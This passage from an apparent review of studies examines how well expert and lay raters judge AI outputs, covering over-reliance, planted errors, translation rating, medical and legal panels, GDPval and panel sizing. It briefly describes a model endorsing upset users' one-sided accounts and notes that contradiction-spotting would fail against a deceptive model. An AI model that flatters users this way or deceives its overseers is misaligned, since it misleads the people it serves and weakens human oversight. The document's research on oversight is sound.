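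Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, and the team didn't assign them at random. Still, GPT-4's answers probably pulled everyone towards the same score. That effect would also narrow any gap between the profiles on a mixed panel.

Participants' backgrounds made no detectable difference. Of the 116 people in the study, 88 had at least a bachelor's degree, 16 had studied or worked in medicine, 10 had studied or worked in law, and three had learned an invented language. But medical experience is relevant to only 12 of the 48 questions, so the other 36 would make any advantage in surgery harder to detect, just as a general science test makes it harder to detect a STEM PhD's advantage in their own field.

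### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Participants gave their probabilities before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and again after their research. The research helped on average. Among people who saw only the model's answer, research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct option. But they also became more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong, and paying for correct answers didn't prevent this.

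Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. They suggest that finding support for any of the model's claims may have made people more confident in its conclusion. On the acid question, for example, a history student could confirm the formula and the arithmetic behind the answer of 8 without learning that the calculation leaves out the water's own ions.

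Another possible explanation is that websites may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong, so that someone who had never seen its answer would tend to make the same mistake. The ten people who worked without the model could provide a rough test. If they also did badly on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, its answers would account for less of the assisted raters' error.

### When raters know what the model doesn't

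An older experiment, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People who could consult a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone on MMLU, which covers factual knowledge in many subjects, and QuALITY, which has questions about long texts. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model, for example by asking for specific facts before asking for an answer.

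Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones on MMLU were associated with worse results. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One explanation is that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

A person who answers the questions she knows and copies the model's answers to the rest can outscore both herself working alone and the model, without spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning. Suppose she knows 30% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest. Alone, she scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 ≈ 48%. If the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer, copying its answers instead of guessing raises her score to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%.

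Her 12-point advantage over the model comes entirely from questions that she can answer and the model gets wrong. As the model improves, fewer of these questions remain. The table also shows what happens if she is right on only 90% of the questions she feels sure about.

| Model alone | Person is always right when sure | Person is right 90% of the time when sure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 69% |
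| 75% | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| 96% | 97.2% | 94.2% |

A slightly overconfident person working with the best model does worse than the model alone. The real advantage of pairing a person with a model would probably be smaller in every case, because people and models tend to get the same easy questions right.

The evidence that Bowman's participants used this strategy is indirect. Hard questions could make conversations longer and wrong answers more likely, even if cross-examination helps. The explanation also doesn't account for the results on QuALITY, where people with the model again did better than the model alone but conversation length made no difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people and models may have brought different skills to reading comprehension.

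The first experiment supports the explanation for factual questions. It used topics that participants were unlikely to know, and the advantage over the model disappeared. Bowman's 2022 result is therefore poor evidence that a generalist can supervise today's leading models, which answer nearly all GPQA Diamond questions correctly.

### Showing raters evidence without a verdict

Raters can still add something if they work on questions where the model is weak. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini chatbot. Raters judged the accuracy of each sentence, such as the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The raters came from Prolific, and the team had screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Specially trained fact-checkers provided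 the reference answers.

The team also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to search the web and judge the same sentences. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the team used the share of verdicts that agreed as a measure of its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

The model's confidence was 62% or less on 280 of the sentences, and it judged 60.5% of those correctly. The raters' majority vote was correct on 71.3% of them. Using the raters' majority votes for these 280 and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% limit using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

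They then tried nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences, with about 72 people in each group. These are the results for individual raters in three of the groups. The 45% isn't in the paper but follows from the other figures.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
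| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the model's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results and quotes helped raters when the model was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but when it was wrong, raters' accuracy fell to 45%. Unassisted raters got 61.5% of the same sentences right, so the alternative explanation for the web-search results doesn't work here. The drop is over-reliance, in which people follow a model into mistakes they would have avoided without it.

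Over-reliance lowers the average only if the model is wrong often enough. If raters reacted as they did in the table, they would do better seeing everything than seeing only the evidence once the model's accuracy passed about 74%. At 87.7%, they would average about 81% when shown everything, against 77% with evidence alone. But the model would score 87.7% without them, so judging by the average makes deference look useful when raters add the least.

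The team also showed raters two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like the paired arguments in the first *Confirmation bias* experiment. Raters no longer over-relied on the model, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without assistance. They had about twice as much text to read as in any other version, and some may have ignored it.

Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Even with this incentive, those who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unassisted raters on sentences the model had got wrong.

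### What practice changed

The team later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters. Individuals working without assistance got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, they improved from 67.3% to 74.1%.

The assistance that had worked before no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters everything, including the model's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that raters had improved with practice on this task and on similar ones for other teams. That is plausible, but the researchers compared groups from the same pool and didn't follow individuals, so some of the improvement could have come from weaker raters leaving.

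Practice may also account for much of the gain in the paper's best result. The researchers got 91.3% accuracy overall by giving raters the search results and quotes and using their majority votes on the difficult sentences, 2 points better than the earlier result with unassisted raters. However, they had opened that round to people from all the previous ones, so many of the raters probably had more experience. In the final round, assisted and unassisted raters came from the same experienced pool, and the combined accuracy was 90.5% with the evidence and 90.3% without it. The number of ratings per sentence differed between rounds, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

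If a team compares newly recruited undergraduates with PhDs who have rated for a month, it could mistake the effect of that practice for the effect of a doctorate. The choice of assistance can also depend on when the team runs its pilot, since help that suits beginners may distract the same people once they have more experience.

### Planted errors in teaching videos

The raters in these studies had little training in the subjects they judged. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people whom the paper describes as experts rated 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. All had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience, so their shared expertise was in teaching rather than in any one of those subjects.

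In the first round, raters scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without help. In the second, they saw the scores and reasons given by EduPanel, an LLM judge built on Gemini 3 Flash. They rated how far they agreed with each score and could change their own. The researchers had told them to verify EduPanel's scores and not copy them, but did not tell them that some were deliberately wrong.

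The 12 videos were each scored on ten aspects, and the researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores by at least 2 points each. They later discarded eight of the alterations, which left nine scores that were too generous and 17 that were too harsh.

The experts distinguished these 26 altered scores from sound ones with an AUC of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUC is the probability that the experts agreed less with a randomly chosen altered score than with a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half.

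The number of errors caught can't be read from the AUC alone, because raters expressed degrees of agreement and the count depends on the cut-off chosen. Suppose, for example, that agreement with the altered scores and agreement with the sound ones follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that caught 15 of the 26 altered scores would then also flag about 16 of the 80 sound ones. That could be acceptable if someone reviews every flagged score, but not if the rater's objection automatically replaces the score.

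The exclusions make the result harder to apply to subject experts. Dong and colleagues dropped alterations if the experts' consensus was unclear or if spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. It makes sense to remove cases without a clear right answer, but the outside-knowledge cases are the ones where a physicist should have an advantage over a teacher of another subject. If the raters had done no better than guessing on all eight excluded alterations, including them would have lowered the AUC to

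(26 × 0.77 + 8 × 0.5) / 34 ≈ 0.71.

The researchers also left out six unaltered EduPanel scores that were more than a point away from the reference. The test therefore compared large, artificial errors with scores that were close to correct. A model's natural mistakes may be harder to notice, especially when they come with a reason that fits them.

On the scores the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw EduPanel's assessment. The drop probably overstates the model's benefit. The person who set the reference scores had read EduPanel's comments, so moving towards EduPanel could also bring a rater closer to the reference. A second look at the videos might also have improved the scores, and the study had no group that revised its scores without the model.

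### Knowing the answer and knowing when to distrust the model

A rater can catch a wrong answer by knowing the right one or by noticing something suspicious in the model's answer. Someone with a profile such as "STEM PhD" may have either ability without the other. For example, a rater with a PhD in a different field may read sources carefully but not know whether a particular reaction is possible.

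In 72 cases from the first *Confirmation bias* experiment, people got the right answer although the model had been wrong. These cases show that the second ability can exist without the first. Only one participant reported already knowing the answer. In 40 cases, people got contradictory replies from the model, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or did both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer this time, so participants didn't need to distrust it. The remaining 11 were mostly slips or lucky guesses.

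General reasoning tests weren't much use for finding people with this ability. Participants' numeracy correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.25), and their scores on a test of whether people resist tempting wrong answers didn't correlate significantly with it.

A rater who looks for contradictions can catch errors only when the model contradicts itself, as GPT-3.5 often did. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception. A rater with subject knowledge can still catch a consistent mistake, but only on the shrinking set of questions that the rater can answer and the model can't.

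These studies don't show how the profiles rank against each other, because their tasks, models and measures all differ. Freelancers scored 74% on questions about law, surgery and Lojban, Prolific raters scored 75% on sentences from Gemini, and teachers had an AUC of 0.77 on videos. A fair comparison would give raters of every profile the same questions and the same assistance.

Such a comparison could also separate the two abilities if raters gave their own answers before seeing the model's. On questions a rater answered correctly alone, the researchers would check whether she kept her answer when the model was wrong. On questions she couldn't answer, they would compare how often she doubted the model's wrong answers and its right ones. A physicist who doubts 30% of the model's answers outside physics, whether they are right or wrong, has no sense of when to distrust it there, however well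 she does in her own field. A history undergraduate who doubts 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones does have that sense, even if she can't correct any of the errors.

A model that is right 96% of the time gives each rater only about four wrong answers per hundred questions, too few to measure either ability well. Researchers would have to select questions the model gets wrong or plant errors, as Dong and colleagues did, and include some that only someone trained in the subject could recognise.

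## Professional and crowd raters judging the same outputs

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) comes close to such a comparison in machine translation, although no model helped the raters. Professional translators and crowd workers rated the same translations of news articles. The translation systems, from 2020, are long out of date, but few studies show as clearly what happens when a team replaces raters of one expertise profile with raters of another.

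One team claimed that machine translation from Chinese to English was as good as human translation, partly because bilingual crowd workers rated the two about equally. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) later objected that the studies supporting the use of crowd raters had tested older, weaker systems. Almost anyone can tell a garbled sentence from a readable one, but it takes more skill to choose between two fluent sentences when one slightly misstates the original.

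### Marking errors in translations

Freitag's team collected ten translations of each text, from English into German (1,418 segments, each roughly a sentence) and from Chinese into English (2,000 segments). People wrote three of the ten German translations and two of the ten English ones, and machines produced the rest. The raters didn't know which were which.

One group of professional translators highlighted up to five errors in each segment and labelled each error with a category and a severity. The errors had these weights:

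- A major error, such as a mistranslation, cost 5 points.
- A minor error, such as an awkward phrase, cost 1 point, or 0.1 if it only affected punctuation.
- A segment too garbled to analyse cost 25 points.
- A purely subjective objection cost nothing.

A segment with one mistranslated word and two awkward phrases would therefore score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and lower scores are better. Leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" counts as a major error because it changes the meaning.

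The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. Because this reason is statistical, the weight doesn't show that readers mind a mistranslation five times as much as an awkward phrase. The choice made little difference here, since counting only major errors gave almost the same ranking.

Crowd workers and a second group of professional translators gave each segment a single mark from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Freitag and colleagues also had the official ratings from WMT, the annual competition the systems were submitted to. The table shows where six of the translations ranked.

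| Translation | Official WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 marks | Professionals, 0–6 marks | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, human B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| German, human A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| German, human paraphrase | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| English, human A | not ranked | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| English, human B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| English, THUNLP (a machine system) | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |

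Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked one machine system, THUNLP, above both human translations into English. They also ranked two machine systems above the German paraphrase, an existing translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could. Freitag's team thinks that crowd workers prefer literal translations because such translations are easier to rate, while professionals can see that a freer one is correct.

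### Separating the rater from the method

Comparing the official ratings with the marked errors can't show whether the raters or the rating method caused the difference, because both changed. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with a human translation, not the Chinese text. For English to German, the official raters were researchers and translators, so inexperienced crowd workers can't explain the difference. But these raters judged different documents for different systems and gave less than one rating for every two segments, so a system could score higher because its documents were easier.

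For German, crowd workers who rated every segment came closer to the professionals' ranking of ten translations than a panel of researchers and translators with incomplete coverage. Of the 45 possible pairs of translations, the panel's official ratings put 16 in the opposite order from the professionals' marked errors, while the crowd workers' 0–6 ratings did so for only four.

The 0–6 marks make it possible to change one thing at a time:

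| What changed | Pairs reversed, German | Pairs reversed, English |
|---|---|---|
| The raters (crowd to professional, both giving 0–6 marks) | 3 of 45 | 17 of 44 |
| The method (0–6 marks to marked errors, both by professionals) | 1 of 45 | 0 of 44 |

The English column leaves out one pair that tied on the professionals' 0–6 marks. A random ranking would reverse about 22 of the remaining 44 pairs, so the crowd's ranking of the English translations was only slightly better than random. The two groups of professionals shared no members and used different methods, yet they ranked the translations almost identically. The choice of raters therefore seems to have mattered far more than the rating method.

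Each segment got three marks from professionals but only one from a crowd worker, so the crowd's averages were noisier. This noise probably doesn't explain the largest reversals. The professionals rated the first human translation into English 0.36 points above THUNLP, while the crowd rated it 0.02 points below. If single crowd marks had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference between two averages of 2,000 marks would have a standard error of √2 × 1.2 / √2,000 ≈ 0.04. Differences in strictness among the 70 crowd workers could add to the noise, but they would have to make it several times larger to hide a 0.36-point gap.

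The crowd workers' average scores for the German translations also covered a narrower range, from 4.85 to 5.31, against 3.32 to 5.16 for the professionals. This fits an older finding that crowd workers are more tolerant of subtle translation errors. The study can't show whether the professionals noticed more because of their training or because they worked more carefully.

Professionals also differed in how strict they were. Among the six who marked errors in the English translations, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, although they rated different documents. These differences had little effect on the ranking because each professional rated all ten translations of a document, so a strict rater was strict with every system. On single segments, the two groups of professionals agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about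 0.5.

### Physicians and lay readers

Two recent studies had experts and lay people rate the same answers from language models, but neither isolates the effect of the raters as well as the translation study does. In medicine, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) collected three models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them, but the two groups used different criteria.

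| Criterion | Rated by | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness | Lay people | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Actionability | Lay people | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay people | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

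Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay people saw little difference between the models. This holds for trustworthiness, but lay ratings of actionability were 0.71 points apart, a larger gap than the 0.54 points in physicians' ratings of accuracy. The models ranked in the same order on every criterion in the table except ease of understanding, where the order was reversed. A team that chose the model patients found easiest to understand would therefore get the one physicians rated least accurate and least complete.

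Lay people also did not reliably place more trust in the individual answers that physicians rated as more accurate. They tended to do so for Gemini's 30 answers (a correlation of 0.47), but there was almost no such relationship for ChatGPT (0.03) or Claude (0.12).

Agreement within the two groups looks about equal, at 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay people. These figures are intraclass correlations (ICCs), which estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. But they describe the reliability of each group's average, and averaging ten people removes more noise than averaging five. A standard formula converts the reliability *R* of an average over *k* raters into that of a single rater:

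single rater = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*).

This gives about 0.16 for one physician and 0.09 for one lay person, so the physician was probably more reliable, though neither would be much use alone. The physicians' specialties included radiology and anaesthetics, so some were probably rating answers well outside their own field, like the non-experts in GPQA.

### Counselling-trained and lay raters

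The other study used much the same criteria for both groups. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna reply to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two raters from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults recruited through Prolific looked for nine behaviours in the replies. The behaviours fell into three categories: soothing the user, reframing the situation and endorsing the user's view of it, such as agreeing that someone else was to blame.

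Both groups rated 60 of the replies. The table reports the experts' agreement as a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It reports the lay raters' agreement as a single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC), so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between lay raters | Cases marked by both experts that most lay raters also marked |
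|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

Chi and colleagues conclude that lay raters often miss endorsement, because they missed 12 of the 30 cases that both experts marked. That seems right, but the figures don't show how much better an expert would do. The two experts caught all 30 by definition, and a third might also have missed many of them, given how poorly the first two agreed. The lay raters' average scores for endorsement had an agreement of 0.41 with the experts' average scores, about the same as between the two experts. Averaging helps the lay raters here, but endorsement was evidently hard for everyone to judge.

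Lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful: 2.73 out of 4 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. LLM judges had compared the versions on nearly 9,000 replies and found that the friend version agreed with the user's interpretation of events more often than the therapist version, by 13 percentage points. A team relying on helpfulness ratings would miss this difference. But nobody asked the experts which version was most helpful, so the study can't show whether they would have ranked the versions differently.

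A similar gap appears in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026). Lay participants rated one of the four models clearly worse than the others, but their ratings didn't differ significantly between the answers that experts had labelled perfect and the rest.

### Sixteen law professors

Some teams recruit only experts. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 American professors of contract law wrote questions like those students ask during office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM could consult the casebook that all the professors taught from.

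The professors then made 2,918 blinded comparisons. Each time, they chose which of two answers they would rather give a student, and they could flag either answer as harmful to learning. They preferred the models' answers to other professors' answers 75.33% of the time on average, and each of the sixteen did so at least 56% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors'.

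Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to spend about three minutes writing each answer and not to look anything up. The results therefore support only the narrow claim that professors prefer these models' short answers to what a colleague writes quickly from memory. Depending on the professor who wrote them, the human answers won between about 3% and 51% of comparisons against the models. The sixteen professors were volunteers from a pool of sixty, and those at top-ranked law schools were overrepresented.

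When at least two professors judged the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% to 68% of the time on the other three types (cases and statutes, legal doctrine, and hypothetical situations). Salinas's team considers this agreement substantially higher than a shared preference for models would produce, and sees it as evidence of a common professional standard.

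Much of the professors' agreement may reflect their overall preference for Gemini. If two professors each choose Gemini 75% of the time, independently of each other, both will choose it in 0.75² ≈ 56% of cases and both will reject it in 0.25² ≈ 6%. They will therefore agree about 62% of the time without sharing any view of the particular answers. Gemini's actual win rates for the different types of question give baselines of about 62% to 65%. Agreement on policy questions is well above this range, but on the other types it is only a few points higher than the baseline.

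Policy questions are about whether a legal rule is a good one, so they often have no single correct answer. The professors agreed more on these than on questions about the content of a case or statute. They appear to share a view of what makes a good policy argument, and a well-argued answer can win even if a professor disagrees with its conclusion.

### The professionals who graded GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach at OpenAI to 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created tasks from their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabelled files produced by models and by people. Each comparison took more than an hour on average because the grader had to read the request and all its reference files first.

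The results cover 220 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders judging 47.6% of its work to be as good as or better than the human professional's. The models in the study have since been replaced, so the win rates are out of date, but the agreement figures are still informative. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with a human 66% of the time.

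Agreement was 71% for the human graders and 66% for the automated grader, but graders choosing at random between two files would agree 50% of the time. The human graders were therefore 21 points above chance and the automated grader 16, a difference of about a quarter. This calculation assumes that each comparison has two equally likely outcomes, and allowing ties would change it. OpenAI recommends human graders and doesn't treat the automated one as a full substitute.

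Disagreement also affected how the team understood the models' failures. In cases where GPT-5 had lost to a professional, the team asked other experts how bad the model's work was. In 23% of their ratings, these experts said GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. In about 3%, they called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. A model could therefore lose a comparison because it made a dangerous error or because one grader preferred the other file, and both losses count equally in a win rate.

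The professionals judged appearance as well as correctness. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude's strength was appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5's was accuracy. Graders may also have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### What agreement can establish

Suppose that one file in each GDPval comparison really is better and that every grader independently picks it with probability *q*. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

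agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

An agreement of 71% gives *q* ≈ 0.82 or *q* ≈ 0.18, because panel members who are each right 82% of the time agree as often as members who are each wrong 82% of the time. The second case is unlikely for experienced professionals, but ruling it out requires outside evidence, such as a calculation the team can check, a translation error it can point to or a patient's eventual diagnosis.

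High agreement shows that raters share a standard and can apply it, but that standard may include a mistake they all make, such as a preference for longer answers. In the law study, length was the only one of the seven style features significantly associated with winning more often. The models still won more comparisons than their style predicted, so style probably accounts for only part of the professors' preference.

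Salinas's team found that Llama-4 Maverick, used as a judge, matched the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor did. The team then used Maverick to rank more models, including several released after the professors had finished. An LLM judge is an inexpensive way to extend a panel, but it reproduces the professors' preferences, including any mistakes they share.

Low agreement doesn't always mean the raters are doing a poor job, because the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose real differences between answers have a variance of 0.5 and disagreement between raters adds another 0.5. The ICC for a single rater is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50. If the same people rate equally carefully a set of answers that are all good, with a variance of only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17. As models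 improve and their answers become more alike in quality, the ICC will tend to fall even among experts.

Agreement also varies by criterion within a single panel. In *MATRI* (2026), which tested an assistant that answers questions about maternal health, experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.45 on correctness but only 0.14 on communication. A single agreement score for the whole panel would have hidden this difference. The experts' judgements of communication are a weak basis for ranking systems because the experts agreed so little on them.

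### When lay raters are wrong and when they want something else

If a translation changes the meaning of a Chinese sentence, a crowd worker who says it preserves the meaning is wrong, however many others agree. Asking more non-experts reduces random mistakes but not the mistakes they tend to share. However, the lay people who found Gemini's medical answers easiest to understand didn't contradict the physicians who found them incomplete, because an answer can be both easy to understand and incomplete.

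On some subjects, a team mainly wants to measure disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to spend some conversations on their values or on issues that divide their community. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what counts as a good reply.

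Guidelines would have increased agreement, but only by replacing participants' own standards with the researchers'. If a religious reader and a secular one rate the same reply about euthanasia differently, neither has necessarily misread it. Kirk's team therefore links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater, so others can see whose preferences an average represents. Even so, the participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

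The same people largely agreed on the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of each quality from 0 to 100, and these three had averages of 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed less on how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. People who disagree about euthanasia can still want the facts in a reply to be correct. A rater who misjudges those facts has made a mistake, even in a study of values.

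Differences in values explain only part of the variation in PRISM. One person's 70 on the slider may mean the same as another's 50, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are hard to compare between people. Asking the same person to rate a reply twice would show how much of the variation is noise.

A team can often separate mistakes from differences in need by giving raters the missing information and asking again. Suppose a lay rater prefers the friend's reply in the emotional support study, and the researchers then point out that it takes her side based on one person's account. If she says she hadn't noticed and changes her rating, the first rating was partly a mistake. If she still prefers the reply because she needed to be taken seriously that evening, an expert's different preference doesn't correct hers.

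## How to size, weight and pay for a mixed panel

To decide how many people to recruit from each profile, and how many questions to give them, a team has to guess where the differences between scores will come from. With several profiles, the formula for a single profile (profile average + person + question + remainder) becomes

score = overall mean + profile + person + question + profile-by-question + residual.

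The person term is still measured against the average for the person's own profile, and the residual is still whatever remains in a single answer. The question term is how much easier or harder than average the question is, now averaged over all profiles. The other terms are new:

- The overall mean is the average over all questions and profiles, with every profile counted equally.
- The profile term is how far the average for one profile, such as STEM PhDs, lies above or below the overall mean.
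- The profile-by-question term is how much easier or harder the question is for this profile in particular, beyond what the profile and question terms already predict.

In this example with invented values, a history student answers the acid question with a chatbot, and judges score her answer between 0 and 1. The overall mean is 0.62, and non-STEM undergraduates average 0.07 below it. She is 0.10 better than her peers, and the question is 0.15 harder than average. Students with her profile score another 0.10 lower on it because they don't know chemistry. Her expected score is 0.62 − 0.07 + 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.40. If the judges give her 0.25, the residual is −0.15.

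She might also be unusually good at this one question, perhaps because her father is a chemist. Since she answers it only once, nobody can distinguish this advantage from luck, so it goes into the residual.

### Why every profile should get the same questions

If all profiles answer the same questions, question difficulty affects every profile's average equally and cancels when one average is subtracted from another. If a team gives its PhDs one random set of 20 questions and its undergraduates another, and question difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.30, the difference in average difficulty between the two sets has a standard deviation of 0.30 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.09. That could hide a sizeable gap between the profiles or create a false one. Recruiting more people wouldn't reduce this error, because they would answer the same two sets.

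The profile-by-question term doesn't cancel. If a set of 20 questions happens to contain five that suit chemists, the PhDs will look better than they would on another set. If this term has a standard deviation of 0.10 in each profile, it adds an error of about 0.03 to a comparison based on 20 questions, but only 0.005 to one based on 820. Spreading the panel over many batches is therefore better than giving everybody the same 20 questions, as long as each batch goes to all profiles, as GIM's did.

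### People or questions

Suppose that people of the same profile differ in ability with a standard deviation of 0.12, that the residual has a standard deviation of 0.40, and that 65 people per profile answer 20 questions each. These values are also invented, although 65 is what GIM would have had if its 195 retained participants had been evenly divided. The standard error of the difference between two profiles is

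√(2 × (0.12² + 0.40²/20) / 65) = √(2 × 0.0224 / 65) ≈ 0.026.

This calculation covers only the questions the panel answered and leaves out the small profile-by-question error. For an 80% chance of getting a significant result (80% power), the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which here is roughly 7 points on a 100-point scale.

| People per profile | Questions per person | Standard error | Gap detectable with 80% power |
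|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 20 | 0.026 | 7.4 points |
| 130 | 20 | 0.019 | 5.2 points |
| 65 | 40 | 0.024 | 6.7 points |
| 65 | No limit | 0.021 | 5.9 points |

Doubling the number of people reduces the standard error much more than doubling the number of questions per person, although both produce twice as many answers. With 65 people, the standard error would not fall below 0.021 however many questions each person answered.

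The advice depends on how much ability is assumed to vary among people of the same profile. If they differed by only 0.06, doubling the number of questions would cut the standard error from 0.019 to 0.015, nearly as much as doubling the number of people (0.013). A pilot with a few dozen participants would give a rough idea of the actual spread.

If each person answers 20 questions, a team needs about 36 people per profile to detect a 10-point gap between profiles, 141 for 5 points and 391 for 3 points. Three profiles allow three pairwise comparisons, and correcting for all three raises the smallest gap the team can detect with 65 people per profile from 7.4 to about 8.5 points. A team that wants to know which profile gains most from a model must also split every profile into people who have the model and people who don't, as OpenAI did in 2024. With the same 65 people per profile, the smallest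 detectable difference between two gains would be about 15 points.

### Twenty answers from one person

Counting answers instead of people makes the standard error too small. In the example, each profile supplies 1,300 answers, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.016 instead of 0.026. The team would then call any gap above about 3 points significant. If two profiles were equally able, the team would still find a significant gap 22% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

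The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers in a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a cluster. Here each person's 20 answers form a cluster and *ρ* = 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.16) ≈ 0.083, so the design effect is about 2.6. The 1,300 answers give about as much precision as 500 independent ones.

Ratings can also cluster by question. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that yield to false medical claims, two people checked about 480 verdicts by an LLM judge, roughly 48 on each of ten medical questions. The study assumed a correlation of only 0.05 within each question, but this gives a design effect of 3.35, so the 480 verdicts are worth about 143 independent ones.

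Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real ratings to measure the effect of tracking which person gave each rating. In one dataset, 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They repeatedly drew simulated panels from these ratings and tested whether each panel could tell a good model from a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across conversations, which preserved each person's rating habits.

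In a second dataset, the same few raters judged all 20 social media comments in a batch, an arrangement closer to GIM's. When Pandita and colleagues kept the batches together, the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. These multiples come from ratings of toxicity and safety, on which people disagree a lot, so the effect may be smaller for questions with right answers.

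On open platforms, a few people often do most of the work. If one of 20 workers supplies half the answers and the other 19 split the rest equally, individual differences affect the average as much as they would with about four workers who each gave the same number of answers. A team can prevent this by capping the number of answers per person.

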